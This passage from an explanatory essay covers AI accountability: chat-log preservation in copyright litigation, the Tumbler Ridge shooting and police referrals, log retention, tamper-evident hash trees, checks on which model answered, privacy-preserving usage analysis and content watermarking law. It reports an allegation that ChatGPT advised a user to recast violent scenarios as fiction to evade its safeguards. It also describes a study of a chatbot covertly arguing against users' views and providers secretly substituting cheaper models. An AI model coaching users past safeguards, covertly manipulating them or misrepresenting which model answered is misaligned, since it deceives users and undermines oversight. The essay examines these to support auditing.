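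On 9 October, the court approved the two sides' agreement to end the order. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to continue preserving output from certain accounts.

The dispute then turned to which conversations the newspapers could see. The Times first sought 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million and estimated that anonymising them would take about 12 weeks, but later resisted handing over the whole sample. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant. Even by that figure, about 2,000 would be relevant, which is plenty for a copyright case.

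OpenAI proposed to search for conversations involving the newspapers and hand over only those. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected this proposal and OpenAI's privacy objection in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A search for a newspaper's name can miss an answer that copies an article without naming its source. Conversations without copying also matter because they help show how often copying happens.

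In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Testing the current ChatGPT could not replace these logs, because OpenAI has changed the system since they were recorded.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

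O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Software flagged the account, and staff considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed it in June 2025 but found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) gives the company's standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

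So OpenAI had a record, and people had read it. If OpenAI made a mistake, it was in deciding what to do next. That decision is easier to criticise after a shooting than it was to make in June 2025, when staff had to compare this account with others whose owners wrote violent things and hurt nobody. No one knows what the police would have done with a warning.

The record was also incomplete, because an account number doesn't identify the person using the account. Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it had software to catch banned users who returned.

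O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders.

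*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. This is one of the better arguments for keeping flagged exchanges, because a company that changes its standard can apply the new one to old cases only if it still has them. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols, according to *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (meadowlakeNOW, 2026).

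The conversations themselves have been much harder to get. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its dealings with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, opened an investigation in June and, in September, ordered the company to produce the information. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company has gone to court to contest the order. According to the province's attorney general, OpenAI also refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

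Most of what the public knows about the alleged conversations comes from the magazine Mother Jones, which did not describe its sources. It reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). If that is true, the chatbot's answers matter as much as the user's prompts. The full log could show whether ChatGPT gave that advice, provided that OpenAI kept both sides of the conversation and nobody altered them.

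British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California on 21 September. The commentator Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company. The best-known California precedent, *Tarasoff* (1976), concerned a psychologist whose patient had said he would kill an identifiable woman. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge such threats, so a reviewer at OpenAI is only loosely comparable.

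According to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, other lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. The chat log can't resolve that dispute, so a useful record for a flagged account would also include who made the decision and why.

### When to tell the police

On 30 October, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It has over a billion users, so that is roughly one referral for every five million. OpenAI gave no baseline, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, so the figure doesn't show whether the new criteria increased referrals. It also doesn't show how many referrals led the police to a real danger.

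The same post promised a regular safety report starting in early 2027 and described new limits on answers about violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will respond more cautiously if a user's recent chats contain warning signs. The second measure requires some memory of earlier conversations.

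A lower threshold could produce many mistaken reports. Suppose 100 of a billion users are planning serious violence, and reviewers correctly report 80 of them but also wrongly report 1 in 100,000 of the others. The police would receive 80 correct reports and about 10,000 mistaken ones, or about 125 mistaken reports for each correct one.

Mistakes of this kind can do lasting damage. In 2021, a San Francisco father photographed his young son's swollen genitals at a nurse's request, and Google's software flagged the photographs. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, The New York Times reported in 2022. A visit from armed officers would be worse, particularly for someone in a mental health crisis.

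Keeping records may also discourage people from asking chatbots for help. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This is indirect evidence about chatbots, but people with frightening violent thoughts, who might be the ones who should talk to somebody, have more reason to worry about being recorded than people reading an encyclopedia.

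Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, favours more transparency rather than wider reporting to police. If companies published their thresholds for reporting and the number of accounts they reviewed, outsiders could at least argue about what companies actually do. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, objects that restricting young people's access to chatbots would still leave companies without rules for what to do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. A law could combine the two proposals by setting a high threshold for referral to police and requiring companies to publish how often they applied it.

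### Transcripts as evidence

Many lawsuits over chatbots depend on saved conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, they quote the conversations at length and allege that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

OpenAI replied that the excerpts lacked context, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both the defence and the family can therefore use the record, and a court that has all of it can judge whether either side quoted selectively.

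Suzanne Adams's son killed her and himself in August 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT. In its lawsuit, her estate alleges that these conversations encouraged his delusions about her. The estate had to rely on excerpts he had posted online, and it complains that OpenAI would not hand over the rest.

Providers also use their logs to investigate organised misuse, and publish some of the results. The AI Security Institute points to reports of state-linked actors who used AI to build false identities and get IT jobs at Western companies, and of influence operations that used it to produce content quickly in many languages. Staff cannot tell a single invented CV from any other, but they can recognise a campaign if related accounts ask for dozens of CVs with the same features. Anthropic used the same method to find the accounts that were copying its models.

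These reports are good evidence that such misuse happens but poor evidence of how common it is, because each company chooses which cases to publish and can't report campaigns it didn't notice.

### Influence spread over many conversations

Some behaviour looks innocent in each individual exchange. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that secretly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to this chatbot, an unmodified one, or an unmodified one followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

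Suppose the policy were a higher minimum wage. Because the chatbot always argues against the user's view, it would tell a supporter about job losses and an opponent about poverty among workers. Both arguments are respectable, and the manipulation lies in the pattern across conversations, so a reviewer who read only one of them would find nothing wrong.

A reviewer with enough conversations could detect it. If an ordinary chatbot argued against the user's view half the time, the chance of it doing so in at least 18 of 20 independent conversations would be

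(190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 ≈ 0.0002

A reviewer could not prove the bias from one conversation. They would have to compare many conversations statistically and know each user's original view, which is itself sensitive information. If the provider had written the bias into the chatbot's standing instructions, a log of those instructions would reveal it much faster, without anyone reading a private chat. The statistical comparison would be needed only if the bias came from the model's training.

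The effect was small. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A 1-point shift could still decide a close referendum if a chatbot reached most voters, but the study tested only one policy and one custom-built chatbot. The result is a weak reason to store everybody's conversations for years.

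The researchers had to ask people what they thought, because a log can record that a chatbot argued for something but not whether anyone changed their mind.

### How much to keep

For a billion answers a day at 4 kilobytes each, and a filter that flags 0.05% of them, three simple policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Text in storage | Available after eight months? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
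| Keep everything for a year | 1,460 terabytes | Yes | One breach can expose a year of everyone's conversations |
| Keep flagged exchanges for two years | About 1.5 terabytes | Only if the filter flagged it | Nobody can study what the filter missed |
| Keep everything for 30 days | 120 terabytes | No | Many injuries and complaints come to light later |

Stored prompts and answers can leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories. A company can encrypt its logs and restrict who opens them, but text it has deleted can't leak from its servers.

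European data-protection law also makes the first policy difficult to defend. A company may keep personal data only for as long as the purpose for holding it requires, and the possibility that something might go wrong is a weak reason to store every user's medical questions for a year. A specific legal duty to keep records would give the company a stronger justification, but legislators would still have to show that the duty was proportionate.

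Keeping only flagged prompts and answers is much less intrusive and would have covered Van Rootselaar's first account. It would not have helped The New York Times, because a filter for violence isn't designed to flag a copied article. The provider also can't measure how much its filter misses.

A combination seems better than any of the three alone. The provider could keep everything for 30 days and flagged exchanges for two years, and preserve the relevant records as soon as someone complains. It could also keep a small random sample for longer, with names and other identifying details removed. A sample of 1 in 10,000 would contain 100,000 exchanges a day. If the chatbot gave a particular kind of dangerous answer once in every 100,000 exchanges, the sample would include about 365 examples a year.

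To catch influence like that in the persuasion experiment, the provider would have to sample whole accounts instead of single exchanges, which makes it harder to keep users anonymous. A sample also rarely helps an individual. It would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the conversation of the man with the painkillers, so his case depends on the 30-day retention period, which had ended by the time his family complained after six weeks. A 90-day period would have saved the record, but the provider would also have kept three times as much of everyone else's.

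## Letting outsiders check the records

The company whose chatbot gave the painkiller advice also writes the log, stores it and decides which parts to hand over. Its staff may be honest, but the man's family would have to trust that they are. Before relying on the log, an outsider needs to know whether anyone altered it, whether any records are missing, and whether the model listed in it produced the answers.

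### Proving that nobody changed a record

Cryptographers have had a good answer to the problem of altered records since around 1990. It is called a *hash tree*:

1. The provider computes a 32-byte cryptographic hash of each record.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results, and so on until one hash remains at the top.
3. It publishes the top hash somewhere it can't later change it, such as a newspaper or a regulator's website.
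4. To prove later that a record belongs to the tree, it hands over the record and the neighbouring hash at each level. The checker recomputes the path to the top and compares the result with the published value.

If someone has since changed "two tablets" to "ten tablets", the values won't match. The proof stays short because each level halves the number of hashes. For a billion records, log₂(10^9) ≈ 30, so the checker needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

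The provider should add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders could guess what a short record contained and check the guess against the hash. The provider can later delete a conversation and keep only its hash, which leaves the tree intact but removes the text that someone could have read.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. A billion answers a day is about 11,600 a second, and *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a rate of more than 130,000 records a second, though for logs from small devices.

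A dishonest provider could keep two trees and show them to different people, so outsiders must be able to compare the published values. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already works this way. Its logs also supply proofs that each new tree contains all of the previous one. The system covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for the actions of AI agents.

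### Finding records that are missing

A hash tree can't show that every conversation is in it. If the provider leaves out a million embarrassing records before publishing the top hash, the remaining records still form a valid tree. The provider could also falsify a record before hashing it.

User receipts would help with both. The provider would send a signed hash of the exchange with each answer, and the user could later demand proof that the tree contains it. If the provider had no such proof, the receipt would be evidence of the gap. If 1 user in 10,000 checks a receipt, independently of what the provider omits, the chance of catching at least one of m omissions is

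1 − 0.9999^m

The chance of detection is about 10% for 1,000 omissions and more than 99% for 50,000. A provider would find it hard to hide a common fault, but it could probably hide one bad conversation unless that user had kept the receipt.

Receipts also work better for people harmed by an answer than for people harmed by a user, because a user who has planned a crime with a chatbot has no reason to report a missing record.

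Some gaps in the records are legitimate, such as those that result from zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, so an auditor might have to request it from the customer rather than from Anthropic.

### Checking which model answered

A receipt doesn't prove which model wrote the text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that a customer who asks for a model by name gets only text back, with no proof that the model wrote it. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or by *quantizing* the advertised one, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. If the provider has substituted another model, the published safety tests may not apply to it.

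The obvious check is to run the prompt again, but as the Richard Feynman test showed, rounding can change the answer. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get round this by keeping the recorded answer. They feed the prompt and the whole answer into a trusted copy of the model and calculate, at each position, which token that copy would have drawn with the provider's random numbers. Because the recorded tokens stay in place, one early difference doesn't derail everything after it. The score for each token is

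δ = z(v) − z(c)

Here c is the recorded token, v is the token the trusted copy would have drawn, and z is the model's score for a token plus random noise. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Rounding usually swaps tokens that were almost tied, so δ stays small, whereas a different model tends to produce a larger δ.

More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. The method could distinguish a heavily quantized model from the original almost perfectly using 300 tokens. It was less reliable at detecting a slightly raised temperature in one model when the honest servers used different types of chip.

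The checker needs the weights, the provider's hidden instructions and the *seed* that determines the random numbers. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, and Karvonen and colleagues have already spot-checked companies that host one. For a closed model, only an auditor with access from the provider could run the test.

Customers can run weaker tests on their own. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes one that compares an API's answers with those from the original weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught a distortion about three times in four. For a closed model, customers can compare the answers only with earlier ones from the same API. This may reveal a change, but not which model is running.

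### Proofs from mathematics and from chips

In principle, the provider could prove that particular weights produced an answer without revealing the weights. Such *zero-knowledge proofs* are still very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by checking random parts of the computation. The prototype took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and an ordinary processor can check proofs of that size in about 10 milliseconds. At the default settings, though, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would require about 6.6 times as many samples.

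Another design needs proofs only for occasional audits. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider first publishes a hash of its model. An auditor then sends ordinary-looking requests and, once the answers arrive, identifies itself and demands proof. The provider can't give the auditor better treatment because it can't tell which customer is the auditor before it answers. It has to save about 1 kilobyte of data per token, or about 1,000 terabytes a day for a billion answers of 1,000 tokens. But the auditor asks for proof immediately, so the provider could presumably delete most of the data soon afterwards.

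*Hardware attestation* relies on a special processor instead. The chip hashes the software and model loaded into a sealed area and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this to a funding agency that scores applications with AI. An applicant could confirm that the agency had scored the right file with the approved model and instructions, and that nobody had changed the result. The system would also write each signed result to a hash-tree log.

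Attestation is fast enough for everyday use, and Apple already uses it to protect the privacy of AI requests on its servers. But Song objects that it moves trust to the chip's manufacturer, whose keys or firmware may be flawed, and that it doesn't work on every type of AI chip. Attestation also can't show that the approved model gives good advice.

### Researchers, auditors and volunteers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request data from very large services, which will include ChatGPT from January 2027. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and whether OpenAI's countermeasures are adequate. Unvetted researchers, including those at non-profits, can get only what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which is probably very little because most answers are private. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch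 is already using the vetted route to study whether Google's AI Overviews reduce visits to news sites.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers choose the question, but a national regulator must approve the request, and the company can ask for changes to protect trade secrets. The Act never defines "data", and Annabell (*Regulating a floating signifier*, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this by offering aggregated, predefined datasets. A doctor couldn't judge from a table of percentages whether ChatGPT's advice about chest pain was dangerous. Article 40 is also a poor way to investigate one person's overdose, because a single overdose is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

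An auditor could instead read a random sample of full conversations and choose the questions. To stop the provider from picking harmless conversations, the auditor would draw record numbers at random after the provider had published the top hash. The provider would then have to produce those records, with proofs. A sample of 10,000 would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers, as would a test of the same size. The auditor would also be reading private conversations without the users' consent.

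Some evaluators get deeper access by agreement. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, can use Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews. This access may reveal problems that no sample of chats would, but it depends on the company's consent.

Volunteers can donate their own conversations, so outsiders don't have to rely on those the provider selects. ChatGPT users can export their history, and participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) did so using their right of access under European data-protection law. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a collection of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined medical conversations from paid volunteers in the same countries.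 Both studies recruited people through the same crowdsourcing platform.

Researchers who rely on donated chats can set their own questions, but volunteers decide what to share. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated chats were more likely to be single and disclosed more to their chatbots than those who declined. Donations will rarely include chats from a fraudster or from someone who died after following bad advice. They are better suited to studying common problems, such as poor medical answers in a language the provider seldom tests.

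Removing names doesn't make such collections anonymous. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, excluded messages in which 1,057 donors described themselves, then asked a language model to guess personal details about them from the rest. It scored 0.86 out of 1 for country and 0.76 for gender, but only 0.51 for age, and it misclassified half of the women as men. Someone who knows a few other facts about a donor could use these guesses to narrow the search, though the guesses alone aren't enough to name anyone.

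### Summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic's *Clio*, now called Anthropic Insights, lets people study conversations without reading them. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards small groups. A model describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

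In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations, and it assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20. For conversations on harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, but an automated auditor found none in the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

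At first, Anthropic chose all the questions, and it still does for its own publications. For example, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that about 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. That would be around five conversations, so the estimate is very rough.

*Enabling independent research* describes a pilot this spring in which Anthropic let teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR set their own questions. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations but received only summaries of them. The agreements let the teams publish findings that embarrassed the company. This is an improvement, although Anthropic still ran the software and decided what to share. It withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mainly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards. The pilot also excluded business and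 API customers.

The 94% figure doesn't show that Insights can measure dangerous advice. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original tests covered topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour, and that the descriptions can exaggerate harm. It advises against using them for strong claims about how common harms are. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that the method isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

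Privacy researchers disagree about how well Insights protects users. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify people from the pilot's results, and the team identified no one. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system that contained invented patients. When the copy used the open-weight model Qwen, they recovered the medical history of up to 65% of the patients with almost no errors. With Claude models, the figure was 17% in the same test and 2% in a later test with 100,000 conversations. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical, while Annamalai and colleagues argue that Imperial's audit didn't rule it out.

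Google's *Urania* adds random noise to provide *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that including or excluding any one conversation hardly changes the results. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images. Their privacy setting, ε ≤ 0.04, means that one conversation can change the probability of a given result by a factor of at most about 1.04. This protects users very well, but it also means that one dangerous answer can't noticeably affect the results. Google's staff chose the questions, which were about topics such as artistic style rather than harm.

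### Trade secrets, cost and current use

Providers have legitimate reasons to limit access, because logs can expose hidden instructions, customers' business plans and successful jailbreaks. Most of these concerns justify requiring auditors to work on the provider's premises under a duty of confidentiality, but don't justify keeping them out. The resources required are a stronger objection to some methods than to others. Anthropic found its pilot slow and demanding to run, mostly because of the reviews and safeguards around the software. Producing a proof for every answer would take far more resources.

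| Method | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hash trees | Routine for website certificates, proposed for AI logs |
| User receipts | Research proposals |
| Re-running answers | Working software, practical for open-weight models |
| Hardware attestation | In use for private AI services, proposed for audits |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototypes, mostly on small models |
| Article 40 requests | In use for other services, ChatGPT from January 2027 |
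| Random samples of full chats | Occasional, as in The New York Times' lawsuit |
| Chat donation | In use by academics |
| Automated summaries | In use by providers, with one pilot for outsiders |

Even the methods that work technically have had little testing as forms of oversight. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves it for future field experiments to test whether an audit trail changes anyone's behaviour. A provider could start with the hash tree, since publishing one top hash a day would cost very little and reveal nothing about its users. In a later lawsuit, the company could show that it hadn't rewritten the relevant conversations, though the family would still need a receipt to prove that a conversation was missing.

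## Marking generated content so its origin can be traced

A receipt or a hash tree helps someone who already knows which conversation to ask about. A journalist who finds a suspicious photo online has the photo but doesn't know which company's model made it, if any did. Marking addresses this by giving each generated item evidence of its *provenance*, meaning where it came from and how it was made. There are three main techniques:

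| Technique | What the provider adds | What the provider stores | How someone checks a found item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | A signed statement of origin in the file | A signing key | Software verifies the signature |
| Watermark | A hidden pattern in the pixels, sound or words | A secret key | A detector looks for the pattern |
| Fingerprint registry | Nothing | A code for every output, or the output itself | The provider searches for a match |

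### A signed statement in the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for signed metadata. Suppose an image generator that follows the standard makes a picture of a flooded street. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and writes a short statement that contains the hash, the tool's name and the fact that AI made the picture. It then signs the statement with the company's private key and attaches it to the file.

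Anyone can later use software to recompute the hash and check the signature against the company's certificate. If someone has painted a boat into the picture, the hashes no longer match. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed statement, so the file carries a history of its changes.

The signature proves who made the statement, but not that the statement is true. The metadata is also separate from the picture, so a screenshot of the flooded street is a new file without the statement. Missing metadata is therefore no evidence that a photo is real.

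### A pattern in the pixels or the words

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. Google DeepMind's SynthID uses one neural network to make tiny changes to an image and another to detect them. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that the watermark is designed to persist through screenshots, resizing and compression, and that OpenAI partnered with Google in May 2026 to add SynthID to its own images.

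Plain text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark has to influence the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple way to do this in 2023:

1. Before the model draws each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list".
2. It slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, which makes them more likely to be drawn. If only one token makes sense, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is", it will nearly always win anyway.
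3. A detector with the same key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It needs neither the prompt nor the model.

Unmarked text also contains green tokens, but only by chance. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, and g of a text's T tokens are green, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a text has 200 tokens, of which 130 are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. An unmarked text of that length would have 130 or more green tokens about once in 75,000 times.

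A 50-token text with the same 65% share of green tokens has a z of only about 2.1, which unmarked text reaches about one time in 60. A university that checked a million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 13 with the first threshold and about 17,000 with the second.

A detector also needs more text when the model had few reasonable tokens to choose from, because a smaller share of the text will be green. To reach z = 4, a text that is 65% green needs about 180 tokens, but a text that is 55% green needs 1,600. Exam answers, which leave the model few choices, are therefore much harder to mark than stories. Adding unmarked text also weakens the signal. If a student puts 200 marked tokens into an essay with 200 of their own, about 230 of the 400 will be green, and z drops from 4.2 to 3.

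IT-Online reports that Claude's watermark uses a different method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. The software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, scores each using a secret key, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. The winners tend to have high scores, which a detector with the key can measure across a whole text. Like the green list, this method relies on the model often having several plausible next tokens, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains.

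Some critics argue that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's rules on marking, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Google's live test of nearly 20 million Gemini responses supports her, since users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings hardly differed between marked and unmarked answers. Those ratings are a crude measure, though, and a novelist might notice differences that most users don't.

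A more serious problem is that, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Claude's mark can appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. A teacher who finds the mark in an essay therefore can't tell whether the student had Claude write it or only correct the spelling.

### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and to make them detectable as artificial. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June, sets out how a company can do this. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate in July, according to Reed Smith, so companies that sign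 it can use it to demonstrate compliance.

The Code normally requires two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is yet effective, interoperable, robust and reliable enough. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the conditions for the metadata. There are three main exceptions:

- Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer on a web page, needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. A PDF or Word file needs both layers.
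- Text of fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, doesn't need a watermark.
- One layer is enough for certain physical products, mainly instructive ones, that technically prevent the output from leaving.

The European Commission (2026) also published guidelines that exclude some output from Article 50, including source code, single words, image captions and messages that only machines read. The code that malware such as PROMPTFLUX requests from a model therefore needs no mark. The guidelines also make exceptions for "real-time ephemeral interactive sessions", where there may be no finished file to mark.

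Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* lists translations among the exclusions too. Claude's watermark can still appear in a translation, so Anthropic seems to mark more than the law requires.

Companies that sign the Code must also provide a way to detect their marks, usually free of charge. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use, but regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups always get free access. The detector must delete uploaded content as soon as the check is complete, apart from minimal data such as traffic logs. If a company closes without replacing its own detector, it must give the detector to the authorities so they can still check old content.

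The rules are looser for text. Providers may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts while it remains less reliable. This is sensible, since an angry parent or employer could easily treat a weak result as proof. But the Act is meant to help people recognise AI content, and an ordinary reader may have no way to check a suspicious article.

Each company also has its own detector, and IPTC notes that fact-checkers have to upload an image by hand to one provider's system after another. This is slow, and false alarms add up, as they would with many DNA-screening models. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1 real photo in 1,000, and their errors are independent, about 2% of real photos will set off at least one.

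By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a standard way to send queries to the right detector, build a shared detector, mark content with a public "signpost" that identifies which detector to use, or choose another solution that works comparably well. A signpost would reduce both false alarms and labour, because a fact-checker would need to run only one detector.

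The Code also requires marks to withstand ordinary changes such as compression, cropping, rewording and printing. But *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that no widely accepted benchmarks exist yet, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. One company could call its watermark robust after testing only a light crop, while another tests a phone photo of a printed page.

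### Dates and signatories

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the EU market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply, a delay the EU adopted in the same package that postponed the high-risk rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky. Content already available before August needs no mark, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

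It is too early to know how many companies comply. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that the EU's common technical standards for marking are unfinished, and that Poland's AI enforcement office, which it calls the first national one in the EU to be fully set up, opened only on 28 October.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the Code, and 103 had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The providers that signed include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Neither xAI, which makes Grok, nor the image company Midjourney is on the list. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with Article 50, and can expect more questions from the authorities.

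Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide, not only in Europe. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company is also adding the watermark to models released before August, though the mark may be unreliable on six older models with some settings. Claude also attaches signed metadata to image files. It doesn't generate audio or video, so Anthropic has no marks for them, as UNU points out.

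The law seems to have changed what companies do. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image generators in 2025, before the duty applied, and found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marks.

### China and California

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before Europe's. Providers must add a visible label, such as a line identifying the text as AI-generated, and a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name and a reference number for the item. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

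Chinese platforms must also check uploads. If a platform finds the hidden label, it has to tell viewers that the item is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the item, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If the platform finds only other signs of AI, it labels the item as suspected. Three levels reflect the platform's uncertainty more accurately than a yes-or-no label, because a platform often can't be sure whether AI made an item.

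In China, a user can ask for output without a visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a log, including information about the user, for at least six months. The log makes it easier to trace a deceptive video to the person who requested it, but also a satirical one, which is a serious risk in a country that punishes people for political speech.

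California's AI Transparency Act came into force on the same day as the EU's rules. It requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to add a hidden disclosure to images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. CREATe calls the Act "very similar" to the EU's rules, which is fair for pictures, but the Act doesn't cover text.

| | EU | China | California |
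|---|---|---|---|
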